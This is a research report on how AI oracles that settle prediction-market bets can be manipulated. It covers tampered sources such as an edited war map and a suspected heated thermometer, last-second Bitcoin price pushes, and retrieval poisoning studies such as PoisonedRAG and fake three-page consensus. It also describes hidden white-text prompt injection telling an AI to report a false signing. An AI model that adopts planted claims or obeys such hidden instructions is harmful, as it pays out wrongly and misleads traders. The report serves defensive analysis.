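# Adversarial manipulation of AI oracles, and how far a committee of models can resist it

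## What an AI oracle is and where an attacker can reach it

An AI oracle is a system in which a language model reads evidence and returns a verdict that triggers a payment or some other action. Its most common use is on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out according to whether an event happens, such as an election win or a ceasefire. The model reads the news and decides which side is paid, so anyone holding the losing side has a reason to interfere with what it reads. Designers have responded with committees, in which a fixed rule combines the answers of several models, or several runs of models, into one verdict. How much a committee helps depends a good deal on where the attacker interferes.

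In this report, "oracle" has its meaning from blockchain engineering. Older writing on AI safety uses the word for something different, a superintelligent machine confined to answering questions.

### The oracle problem

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and moves money when its conditions are met. Every computer in the network runs the same program and must arrive at the same result. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that contracts therefore cannot fetch outside information themselves, since a website could return different answers from one minute to the next. A system called an oracle has to report the information to the blockchain, and the contract pays according to that report even if it is wrong. The need to trust the oracle is called the oracle problem.

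Engineers can secure the delivery of data fairly well. Cryptography and special hardware can prove that a figure came unaltered from a named website. They cannot prove that the website was right, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A review article, *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025), calls the difficulty epistemological for this reason. It concludes that a language model can filter and infer but cannot remove the need for trust, because it depends on its inputs like any other oracle.

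Committees are an old idea in this field. Several servers fetch the data separately, and a rule combines their reports. Allen and colleagues note that this guarantees faithful relay as long as the share of malicious servers stays below some limit, for instance a third. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the source, so honest servers that all fetch the same false page will agree on a falsehood. A committee of language models has the same weakness.

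Language models widen what an oracle can handle. Older oracles mostly relay clean data such as prices and scores, whereas a model can read an insurance claim alongside a police report, or judge whether two governments have reached an agreement. The drawback is that almost any text on the web may be able to influence a payment, rather than only a few agreed data feeds.

### One question, from wording to payment

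UMA is a protocol in which anyone may propose an answer to a question and anyone else may dispute it. Polymarket, a prediction market built on a blockchain, uses it to settle bets. One question that UMA (2025) says its oracle can handle is whether there was a trade deal between China and Vietnam before June. Suppose a committee of models has to settle that question.

The first place an attacker can try is the wording of the question, such as whether a "deal" needs signatures or only an announced framework, and which time zone determines when June begins. The platform writes these rules, so an outsider has little direct access to them. However, Polymarket may publish "additional context" after trading has begun, provided it does not change the fundamental intent of the question, and users can request such a clarification in a public channel. Loose wording also helps an attacker indirectly,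 because he can argue about what the question means without disputing the facts. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trading volume whose outcome depended on whether the Ukrainian president's jacket and trousers counted as a suit.

Next, the system searches for sources. Kota's test system puts the question into a fixed template, asks a search engine for up to ten sources and drops anything published more than one day after the market's resolution date. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) describes an oracle built at Chainlink Labs, part of a large oracle provider. Before searching, that oracle has a model rewrite the question with explicit dates. The outsider has the most freedom at this step, because he can publish a page, give it a title close to the likely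 query and put any date on it.

The search results become the evidence packet, the set of documents that a committee member receives with the question. In Kota's system, the packet holds titles, addresses, publication dates and extracted passages. An outsider cannot edit the packet directly but can publish pages that end up in it. Kota gave every model the same packet so that differences between their answers would reflect reasoning rather than luck in searching. This is sound for an experiment, but in a live system one planted page would reach every member at once. Vass and colleagues collect the full text of each cited page instead of excerpts, which makes the process easier to audit. It may also bring in comments, footers and text hidden from human visitors, unless a filter removes them.

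Each member then returns its answer. An attacker normally has no access to the model itself, only to the material it reads, which can include market prices as well as documents. UMA's experimental agent, the Optimistic Truth Bot, has a layer that checks each answer against the live market price. According to UMA (2025), the layer marks an answer unsafe if the price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. After four failed rounds, the bot records "Too Early", waits five minutes and starts again. The check is meant to catch bad data and probably does, but a trader with enough money might move the price to delay a correct answer.

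The system then applies a k-of-n threshold rule to the votes, so k of the n members must agree before it issues a verdict. Unless the operator lets outsiders run members, an outside attacker cannot vote and has to influence the members' votes through the earlier steps.

The dispute stage comes last and gives outsiders a formal role. Anyone can challenge a proposed answer by posting a bond, and holders of UMA's token vote on contested answers. On Polymarket, an undisputed resolution takes about two hours and a disputed one takes four to six days, so a false page may only need to go unnoticed for those two hours to produce a wrong resolution.

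### Three ways to interfere with the evidence

Source tampering means changing what a trusted source reports, or the thing it measures. If the rules of the trade question named a ministry's online list of agreements, an attacker who got an entry added to that list would not need to deceive any model, because every model would read the list correctly. *When prediction markets fail*, published by a16z crypto, an investor in the field, recounts an alleged case in which someone edited the online map that a contract on territory in Ukraine used as its source. The article also shows how much a contract can depend on one page even without an attacker. A bet on when a US government shutdown would end depended on the Office of Personnel Management's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not change until 13 November, so traders who had picked the 12th lost.

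In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants documents that a search will return and the model will treat as fact, without tampering with the trusted sources. For the trade question, he might set up a site that looks like a regional business newspaper and publish a report of a signing ceremony on 30 May, under a headline that repeats the question almost word for word.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads as data, and the model follows them. A web page might describe the unfinished talks accurately but also contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to report that the two countries had signed. *The Deception Delta* (2026), a study of language models that analyse smart-contract code, uses the term in the same sense.

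A false claim and a hidden command call for different defences. Separating instructions from data helps against the command, but not against the invented newspaper, whose report is the kind of data the model should be reading. A model can better resist a false claim when it has something to check the claim against. *The Deception Delta* cites an experiment by Thornton, who planted misleading comments in source code over 9,366 trials and found that the models' detection of vulnerabilities changed by only −5% to +4%. The explanation offered is that the models could compare the comments with the code beside them. An AI oracle reading about a signing ceremony can compare a report only with the other documents in the packet, so an attacker's chances presumably rise when honest reporting is scarce.

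### What the attacker wants and what it is worth

The attacker's obvious aim is a wrong verdict, such as Yes when the truth is No. If the committee's threshold for a verdict is k matching votes, the attacker must get k members to give the false answer.

An attacker may also want to prevent any verdict. Delay helps a trader who hopes to sell a bad position before the question is settled, or who expects human voters to favor him more than models would. If k of a committee's n members must agree, he can block a verdict by diverting n − k + 1 of them. In a committee of five with a threshold of four, he needs four members to force a wrong verdict but only two to block one, and raising the threshold makes false payments harder to obtain but verdicts easier to block.

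An attacker's remaining aim is a premature verdict, which is easy to overlook because the answer may later come true. In March 2025, a Polymarket market with about $7 million in trading volume asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that somebody proposed Yes before any qualifying agreement existed, and that the settlement process accepted the proposal despite a challenge. Early proposals are common. They account for more than 80% of disputes according to UMA, and for more than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues observed. Most are probably due to haste or error, so a deliberate one is hard to identify.

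Whether any of this is worth trying comes down to a short sum:

expected profit = probability of success × payoff − cost

An attacker can make far more than they spend. Liu and colleagues point out that tokens for the losing side trade near zero once the real outcome is clear, so an attacker can buy them cheaply and then push the settlement towards that side, so that each token redeems at full value.

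In an invented example, it is early June, no deal exists, and Yes tokens on the trade question cost 3 cents each. The attacker buys 200,000 of them for $6,000 and spends $4,000 on planted websites. If the verdict is Yes, he collects $200,000. With a 10% chance of success, his expected profit is 0.10 × $200,000 − $10,000, or $10,000, and he would break even with a 5% chance.

Suppose a committee cuts the attacker's chance of success to 4%. He now expects to lose $2,000 and, if he is sensible, stays away. But in a market deep enough for him to buy two million tokens at the same 3 cents, his cost rises to $64,000 and his possible payoff to $2 million, so at 4% he expects a profit of $16,000. In practice his own buying would push the price up, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, a committee that is safe enough for a small market may not be for a large one.

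Existing protocols try to make attacks unprofitable by raising their cost. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* starts from the premise that lying should cost more than it is worth, and Liu and colleagues require that the stake needed to control a vote be at least as large as the potential gain from a wrong settlement. These rules bind people who put up money to propose or vote. An attacker who plants a web page and leaves the voting to honest models has no stake to lose. An operator can respond by lowering the attacker's chance of success, making planting more expensive, or limiting AI verdicts to low-value markets, which Allen and colleagues suggest as a way of living with ordinary errors.

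### How often single models err when nobody is attacking

The most cited figures come from Vass and colleagues at Chainlink Labs. They ran their system with GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, all from markets with more than $100,000 in trading volume, and compared its answers with the recorded resolutions. It matched 89.3% of them overall, with 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. Many of the errors involved time, such as counting how often someone had posted about a subject in a given month or deciding which of two announcements came first. The system did better when the question included explicit dates.

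Sources disagree on the accuracy of UMA's bot. Kota puts it at about 90%, and Allen and colleagues put it at 75%. UMA's June 2025 post, written after more than 3,000 markets, reports roughly 78% across all market types and 95% for markets that resolved Yes or No, excluding those that resolved as an even split or as too early. The post's summary gives "upwards of 90%", which is probably the source of the higher figure. The 78% figure is the relevant one for an oracle that has to handle every question it receives. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) repeats both figures and adds that an attempt about a year earlier had reached only 60%. It also confirms that the bot was still running alongside the human proposers without submitting answers to the chain.

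UMA compares the bot with a human record of 98.2%, but the two numbers measure different things. The human figure is the share of proposals that nobody disputed, and an undisputed answer can still be wrong.

Models do somewhat better in newer tests. Wen and colleagues took 259 disputed Polymarket markets, a harder sample than most, and asked five models to settle each one three times. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final resolution in 89.58% of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88.03% and GPT-4o in 78.38%. These figures measure agreement with UMA's voters, so a model that was right where the voters were wrong would be scored as wrong. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an estimated error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%, based on four wrong answers in a sample of 100 that an expert checked by hand. That system combined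 three Gemini 3 Pro agents with Claude Opus 4.5 for disputed questions, so its error rate is weak evidence about any single model. Kota's committee of three cheaper models scored only 83.43% on a different set. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

Allen and colleagues treat protection against attack as a separate matter from errors of this kind. That is reasonable for measurement, but an attacker can choose which market to target. He has little reason to pick a football score that the model gets right 99.7% of the time when he can pick a trade negotiation with vague wording and only three news reports about it. An average over a thousand markets does not give the error rate for markets like that one. It is also unclear whether more models would lower that rate. Vass and colleagues themselves doubt that consensus alone can remove biases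 that models share because they increasingly learn from the same data.

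## Bets settled on tampered sources

Between November 2025 and August 2026, bettors on Polymarket appear to have profited from tampering with three sources: a map, a thermometer and the price of Bitcoin. No language model is known to have judged any of these bets. The cases are still relevant to AI oracles, because an oracle working under the same contracts would have read the same sources.

### A road junction in Myrnohrad

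The edited map that a16z crypto mentions belongs to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. Polymarket's contracts on the war in Ukraine name this map as their primary source. According to CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk*, the contracts use a rival map, DeepStateMap, if ISW's becomes unavailable. One contract paid out if Russia captured the town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025.

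Russia had not captured the town. But shortly before the bet was due to settle, a road junction there turned red on ISW's map, and Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, reports that this was enough to settle the bet as Yes. Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, and the bets with the longest odds returned up to 33,000%, which implies a purchase price of about a third of a cent.

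The false shading lasted about a day at most, though accounts of the timing conflict. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) dates an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the night of 15–16 November, Washington time, and says staff removed it before work began on the 16th. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the apparent capture most of a day earlier, just before 10:48 UTC on the 15th, which was early morning in Washington. One of the two may have the date wrong.

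ISW apologized to its readers and, on 18 November, removed a researcher's name from its website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him, but ISW has not confirmed this, and the article identifies no bet that he placed. Neither ISW nor DeepState, which publishes the backup map, had agreed to protect its map from bettors. ISW said it objects to gamblers using its maps. DeepState said it had authorized no betting service to use its data (Meduza, 2025).

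### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket also takes bets on the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. Until April 2026, Polymarket settled these bets using an automatic station run by Météo-France, the national weather service, at Charles de Gaulle airport. Because only the day's maximum counted, a few minutes of falsely high readings could decide the bet.

On 6 April the sensor's reading jumped to about 22°C at around 7 p.m., after averaging 18°C that afternoon (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). It jumped again on 15 April. The temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity plunged, according to station figures in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after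 surge in Polymarket bets*. No neighboring station recorded either spike, according to the Greek daily Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026).

The two days' contracts drew about $1.4 million in bets. An account only a few days old won about $14,000 on the first, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a trader won $21,398 on the second. Reports differ on whether that trader bet on 22°C or against 18°C. Ta Nea cites an analysis by the blockchain firm Bubblemaps of a bet against the expected temperature that returned 180 times the stake. If this was the same trade, the trader risked only about $120.

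Tampering is suspected but unproven. Members of a weather forum guessed that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, which nobody has confirmed. Météo-France told DL News that it based its complaint to the airport police on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data. Reports up to mid-May 2026 describe an open investigation and mention no arrest or charge. Under French law, tampering with an automated data system carries up to seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

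Polymarket let the payouts stand. On 19 April it switched the Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport without announcing the change. Critics pointed out that the bets still depended on a single provider, and anyone who could tamper with the old station's thermometer could presumably tamper with the new one too.

### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

The best-documented case is Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, launched on 12 February 2026. It pays $1 if the price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above the price at the start, and nothing otherwise. Until August, it settled on a single price that Chainlink published at the close. To produce that price, several data firms each compute an average across many exchanges, weighted by trade size. Each node operator takes the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median across operators. A trader holding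 the contract could move the real price by buying or selling Bitcoin in the last seconds, without access to anyone's instrument or website, and Chainlink would then report that price correctly.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. It compared trading in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window with trading in the first 25 ten-second slices, before and after the contract launched. After the launch, net buying or selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. The increase was largest in the roughly 6% of windows where Polymarket's odds were still close to even, so a small push could change the result. About a tenth of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, and about a quarter in the near-even windows, whereas real news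 about Bitcoin's value would have moved the price permanently.

To pick out individual windows, they used a ratio:

push intensity = |net order flow in the last ten seconds| ÷ median |net order flow| in the first 25 slices

They classed the top tenth of windows by this ratio, 1,613 of 16,073, as manipulated. The ratio uses neither the contract's price nor its outcome. In normal windows, a side that Polymarket priced at 90% or more ten seconds before the close lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows where the late orders ran against such a side, it lost 34% of the time.

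Those percentages show that late orders decided bets, but they don't establish why traders placed them, since a large late order moves the price whatever its motive. The innocent explanation is hedging, where someone who has sold the contract buys Bitcoin to cover the risk. Dai and colleagues reply that a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to hedge, and that a hedge would build up over the window instead of arriving in one burst. Together with the reversal and the timing of the launch, this makes a fairly strong case that traders pushed the price deliberately.

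The estimate of gains is weaker. The study labels as manipulators the 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Over two months, these wallets gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. But any rule that selects wallets by profit will produce a profitable group, including some traders who were merely lucky. The study notes that the 821 wallets roughly broke even in normal windows, but lucky traders would do the same.

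The first version of the paper appeared on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On 7 August, Polymarket began settling the contract on the average price over the last 30 seconds, and a week later it lengthened the averaging period to 60 seconds. The late surge then largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes beat the favored side no more often than chance moves did in normal windows. A fresh set of 921 wallets, chosen by the same rule, made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the switch and $8,000 in an equal period afterwards. Wallets that had won by luck would also have made less afterwards, so the change in outcomes is better evidence that averaging worked than the drop in profits.

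### Pressure on a reporter

A source can also be a person. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported the impact. Traders had put more than $14 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. A drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil counted as Yes, but intercepted missiles did not count, even if they landed and did damage. Anyone holding No therefore needed the explosion to have been caused by debris from an interception.

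Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes what followed. Strangers asked him for a correction, and then a forged email circulated in which he appeared to promise one. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian to change the story. By 15 March Fabian was receiving threats, including one from a man who said he stood to lose $900,000. He did not change the story and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket confirmed the substance of his account when it condemned the harassment and said it had banned those involved. According to Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*, in mid-March the contract had twice come out as Yes and was awaiting a final decision from UMA.

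The attempt failed, but it shows that a reported fact may depend on only a few people. In one of the messages, the sender complained that an Indian business site was already quoting Fabian's report. A model with both articles in its evidence packet might count them as two independent sources, even though they relied on the same witness.

### Why extra members do not help

Suppose a contract names one source, an attacker has falsified it, and each of n honest members reads it correctly with probability r. If the members misread independently, the chance that at least k of them return the attacker's value is

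P = Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

With r = 0.95, a single model gives the false answer 95% of the time, and a committee of five with a threshold of four gives it 97.7% of the time. The committee filters out stray misreadings as usual, but here only a stray misreading could have spoiled the attack. Adding better models makes the false answer slightly more likely.

A well-informed committee member can't easily correct the error either. If a model had answered No on Myrnohrad because the news showed Ukrainian troops still in the town, its answer would have been wrong under a contract that made the map decisive, even though it was right about the war. The remedy has to be in the contract's terms or in how the system reads the source.

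a16z crypto argues that corrupting the sources a model relies on is costly and uncertain compared with bribing an oracle or editing a map. That may be true of a major newspaper. But a map is itself a source that a model might rely on, and if the suspicions about Paris are correct, the attacker needed little more than a way to reach the sensor.

### Defenses at the source

The most direct defense is for the contract to name several sources and require them to agree. Polymarket's backup map didn't help in November because it applied only if ISW's map was unavailable, and ISW's map was online but wrong. Requiring more sources to agree, like raising a committee's threshold, makes it harder to force a wrong answer but easier to block any answer. For numbers, taking the median of several sources also limits the effect of tampering with one. Suppose three stations near Paris have true maximums of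 18.5, 18.8 and 19.0°C, and someone heats the second until it reads 21.9°C. The median rises only from 18.8 to 19.0°C.

Reading several sources works only if no single act can move them all. Chainlink's price drew on many exchanges, but traders who profit from price gaps keep prices on those exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other, so moving the price on one soon moved it on the rest. Sources also disagree when nobody has tampered with them, as maps of a moving front line often do, and this leaves more questions without a verdict. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, an essay by a company developing such systems, acknowledges that a single source may be more accurate when nobody interferes, and that reading more sources costs more.

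Averaging over time suits prices and measurements. If an attacker shifts a value by Δ for s seconds of an averaging window of T seconds, the average moves by

Δ × s / T.

Polymarket's 60-second average cuts the effect of a ten-second push to a sixth of what it was. An attacker could keep pushing for the whole minute, but that requires more money and gives other traders time to trade against him. Dai and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this. A longer contract also helps, because the price has more time to move away from the starting level before the end. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled on the same kind of single price, yet late order flow rose by only about 7% and did not produce the later reversal.

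The same arithmetic applies to Paris. Suppose the contract had used the highest hourly average, and the sensor had read 5°C too high for 12 minutes of an hour when the true temperature was 16.9°C. That hour would have averaged 17.9°C, probably still below the warmest hour of the afternoon. The attacker would have had to heat the sensor for much longer, with more risk of someone noticing.

An oracle can't average a map, but it can wait before reading it. Anyone who checked the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) map a day after the Myrnohrad deadline would have found the false advance gone. ISW has since made waiting easier by putting a note on the map while editors are working and another once the day's changes are final. It asks readers to treat only the final version as its assessment. Waiting does keep traders' money locked up for longer.

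Waiting helps little unless somebody corrects the record in the meantime. Weather enthusiasts reported the first Paris spike to Météo-France the same evening, but the false maximum would still have settled the bet unless the agency withdrew it. A fixed delay would not have protected the Bitcoin contract, because the attacker would have known when to push the price instead.

Corroboration means checking the named source against evidence that is not used to settle the bet. In Paris, readings from the neighboring stations and the drop in humidity made experts suspicious. Traders had also questioned ISW's map in October 2025, when it showed a Russian advance at a railway in Kupiansk that two competing maps did not show. Such a mismatch is a good reason to hold the payment, but it does not prove tampering, since front lines are hard to establish.

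A committee of models could do well at checking the source named in the contract against others, because its members can compare many documents quickly. The contract should specify what happens when they find a conflict. If the members can overrule the named source, anyone able to plant web pages gains another way to manipulate the outcome. Escalating conflicts to human judges is safer, though an attacker who only wants to delay settlement could then manufacture a conflict to do so.

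### What a proof of provenance covers

A secure web connection protects a page on its way to the reader but doesn't let the reader prove to anyone else what the website sent. The reader and the website share the secret keys that authenticate the data, so the reader could have forged the page. Cryptographic proofs of origin let other people check where the page came from, either by involving a third party in the connection or by fetching the page inside sealed hardware that signs the result.

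Chaos Labs' *Chaos Proofs Oracles* describes a commercial version, which the trading firm Wintermute chose for a market on the 2024 US presidential election. The operator names trusted outlets in advance, such as the Associated Press or CNN. The oracle proves that an article is exactly as the outlet published it, and a language model then extracts the answer, such as who won. This protects against anyone, including the operator, who alters the article between the website and the model.

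A valid proof of what ISW's map showed that November night would still have certified the red junction, because the site did display it. The same is true of the Paris reading, because the station did report 21.9°C. Chaos Labs says that its oracles "do not act as arbiters of truth". It also argues that models resist manipulation because they hold no financial positions. That is a fair point about bribery, but it does not apply to a doctored page.

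Proofs are more useful when an oracle collects several over time. One taken at the deadline and another the next morning would have shown that the Russian advance in Myrnohrad had been removed from the live map overnight. An operator could hold payment whenever two proofs differ, and anyone disputing the result would still have a record of the change.

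## Documents planted for a retrieval system to find

An attacker who cannot tamper with a map or a thermometer can still publish a misleading web page for an AI oracle to find. This attack, called retrieval poisoning, works because AI oracles generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. RAG lets a model answer questions about events that happened after its training, which an oracle has to do for almost every bet.

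A RAG system consists of a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever converts the question and every text into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It then ranks the texts by their similarity to the question and passes the top few to the model. On the open web, a search engine serves as the retriever.

A planted document has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it high enough to return it, and the model must then take its answer from it. The attacker's chance of success is therefore

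chance that the system retrieves the document × chance that the model adopts its claim after reading it.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, February 2024), the founding experiment, took 100 factual questions from each of three public collections and had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer to each one. Each planted text began with the question itself, so that it would match the query closely enough to be retrieved. The rest was a passage of about 30 words in which GPT-4 presented the wrong answer as fact. If a model that read only this passage did not give the wrong answer, GPT-4 wrote another, and two or three attempts were usually enough.

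Zou and colleagues added five planted texts per question to databases of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million genuine texts. The attack succeeded 97%, 99% and 91% of the time respectively with Google's PaLM 2 as the model, and 97%, 93% and 92% of the time with GPT-4. The method required no access to the model or the retriever, and no knowledge of what else was in the database.

Both parts of the planted text, the question and the false passage, contributed to the attack. On the smallest database, texts with the question alone always came up in the search but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Texts with the false passage alone produced it only 69% of the time, because the retriever missed about half of them.

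The system gave the model only the five best matches, and the attacker had planted five texts, so in most cases the model received only planted texts and no conflicting evidence that might have changed its answer. The result is therefore less alarming than the size of the databases makes it look.

Several defenses failed. Rewording the question before the search, so that it no longer matched the planted texts exactly, only cut the attack's success rate on the smallest database from 97% to 87%. GPT-4 had written the planted texts fluently, so a filter for unnatural prose could catch them only by throwing out many genuine texts too. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect because each planted text was worded differently. More elaborate RAG systems, which check whether a retrieved text is relevant but not whether it is true, still gave the attacker's answer 73% to 87% of the time, since the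 planted texts were relevant.

Retrieving more texts only partly protected the system. When it retrieved 50 texts instead of five, about 45 were genuine, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one collection.

Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the method remains relevant. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defense, still cites the experiment as the first systematic demonstration of the attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later version that plants only one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

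### From a closed database to the open web

An attacker who can write to a closed database can be fairly sure that its retriever will find a text that closely matches the query. On the web, an attacker has to compete with other pages for a place in the first few search results. Companies spend more than $80 billion a year on search optimization, which suggests how hard this is.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied an attacker who avoids having to promote a new page by adding a comment to one that search engines already return, such as a popular Reddit thread. The researchers put 176 questions to three open-source research agents, which run many searches and write a report from the results. The agents used real Google results, but to avoid polluting the web, the researchers inserted the comment after Google had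 returned the page and before the agent read it.

Adding about 13 words to a web page recommending an invented business or product was often enough to get the invention into an agent's report. The most susceptible agent, Co-STORM, retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs. It named the invention in about half of those runs, or 30.7% of all reports. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool.

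Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 more recent models but measured only the second condition. They assumed that the attacker's pages already appeared in the search results, and replaced one or three of ten real results with fake pages promoting a particular product or service. Across all the attacks, the success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

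These averages understate the danger for the weaker models, because they include methods that almost never worked, such as instructions hidden in a page. A real attacker would pick the best method available. The most effective method used three pages: an apparent authority, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both. It succeeded in 37.2% of cases on average, and in 75% against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

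The most resistant models withstood the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the fake pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini, which was fooled by 0.8% of attacks, searched little and seemed to rely on what it had learned in training. That would not help an oracle, which has to settle questions about events more recent than the model's training data. None of the 264 attacks on Claude succeeded, but that is consistent with a true success rate of about 1%, and Chen and colleagues did not tailor the fake pages to the model under attack.

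A fake consensus succeeded much more often when it appeared to come from more separate sources. On Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Neither repeating the same source nor moving the fake pages higher in the results increased the success rate.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that rank matters little, but it found that documents beyond the first had limited influence too. It tested agents that write long research reports, and a source's apparent authority and style of presentation had more effect than either factor. The difference in tasks may explain why the studies disagree. On either account, an attacker needs to get only a handful of pages into the results.

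### The Pravda dispute

The best-known case of planting documents on the real web involves Russian propaganda. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The network consists of about 150 websites that mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, though The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the network's sites. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network's real audience was AI models.

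In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts about Pravda's claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all of its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation. But their own test was small, and they ran it in English on a single day.

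The dispute is mostly about the cause. NewsGuard blames "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false stories so that they enter a model's training data or its search results. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would make Pravda appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. Instead, of the 34 answers that cited it, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from prompts that closely matched stories found only on Pravda sites. They blame data voids, subjects on which reputable sources have published little.

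This explanation fits their results better, but it does not rule out manipulation. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the network's content in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages used to train models. Models can therefore be trained on that content, but the finding does not show how much it changes their answers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids deliberately.

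The cause matters less for an AI oracle than in a debate about propaganda, because a gap in coverage is also the best place to plant a document, though planting one there does not guarantee success. The five prompts that matched stories only the Pravda network covered produced 160 answers, and 20 of them cited the network. Across all 13 prompts, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

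### One page about hot dogs

As a test, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his little-visited personal website in 2026 that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It cited an invented contest in South Dakota and put him first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Search interest in the subject had been a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, so his article had almost no competition.

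Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later imitated the experiment with an article that put her in first place, but the chatbot she targeted kept naming Germain. By then his page had support from his BBC article about the experiment and a few blog posts. Germain thinks this extra coverage explains her failure, even though the BBC article said the claim was untrue. If he is right, a few existing pages can stop a new one from changing a chatbot's answer, and a published correction can inadvertently make a chatbot more likely to repeat the false claim.

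These are anecdotes about a joke, and nobody counted how many similar attempts failed. But they show that someone with no special access met both conditions on the live web with a single page.

### Why thin coverage helps the attacker

Obscure questions are easiest to poison because there are few genuine pages to displace the planted ones from the evidence packet or contradict them.

Planted documents can make up more of what an oracle reads when few genuine reports cover the subject. Suppose an oracle reads ten search results, and an attacker has published eight fake news reports on eight different sites, all claiming that an agreement was signed. If the question is about a summit between the United States and China, the fakes compete with hundreds of genuine reports, and perhaps one gets into the results. If the question is whether two provincial port authorities signed a cargo agreement,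 only two local newspapers may have covered the talks, so all eight fakes get in. The attacker does the same amount of work in both cases, but his share of the results rises from 10% to 80%.

He doesn't need all eight fakes. With three, the packet for the obscure question would contain two genuine pages, three planted ones, and five that mention ports or cargo but neither support nor contradict the claim. The planted pages would then make up 60% of the relevant evidence.

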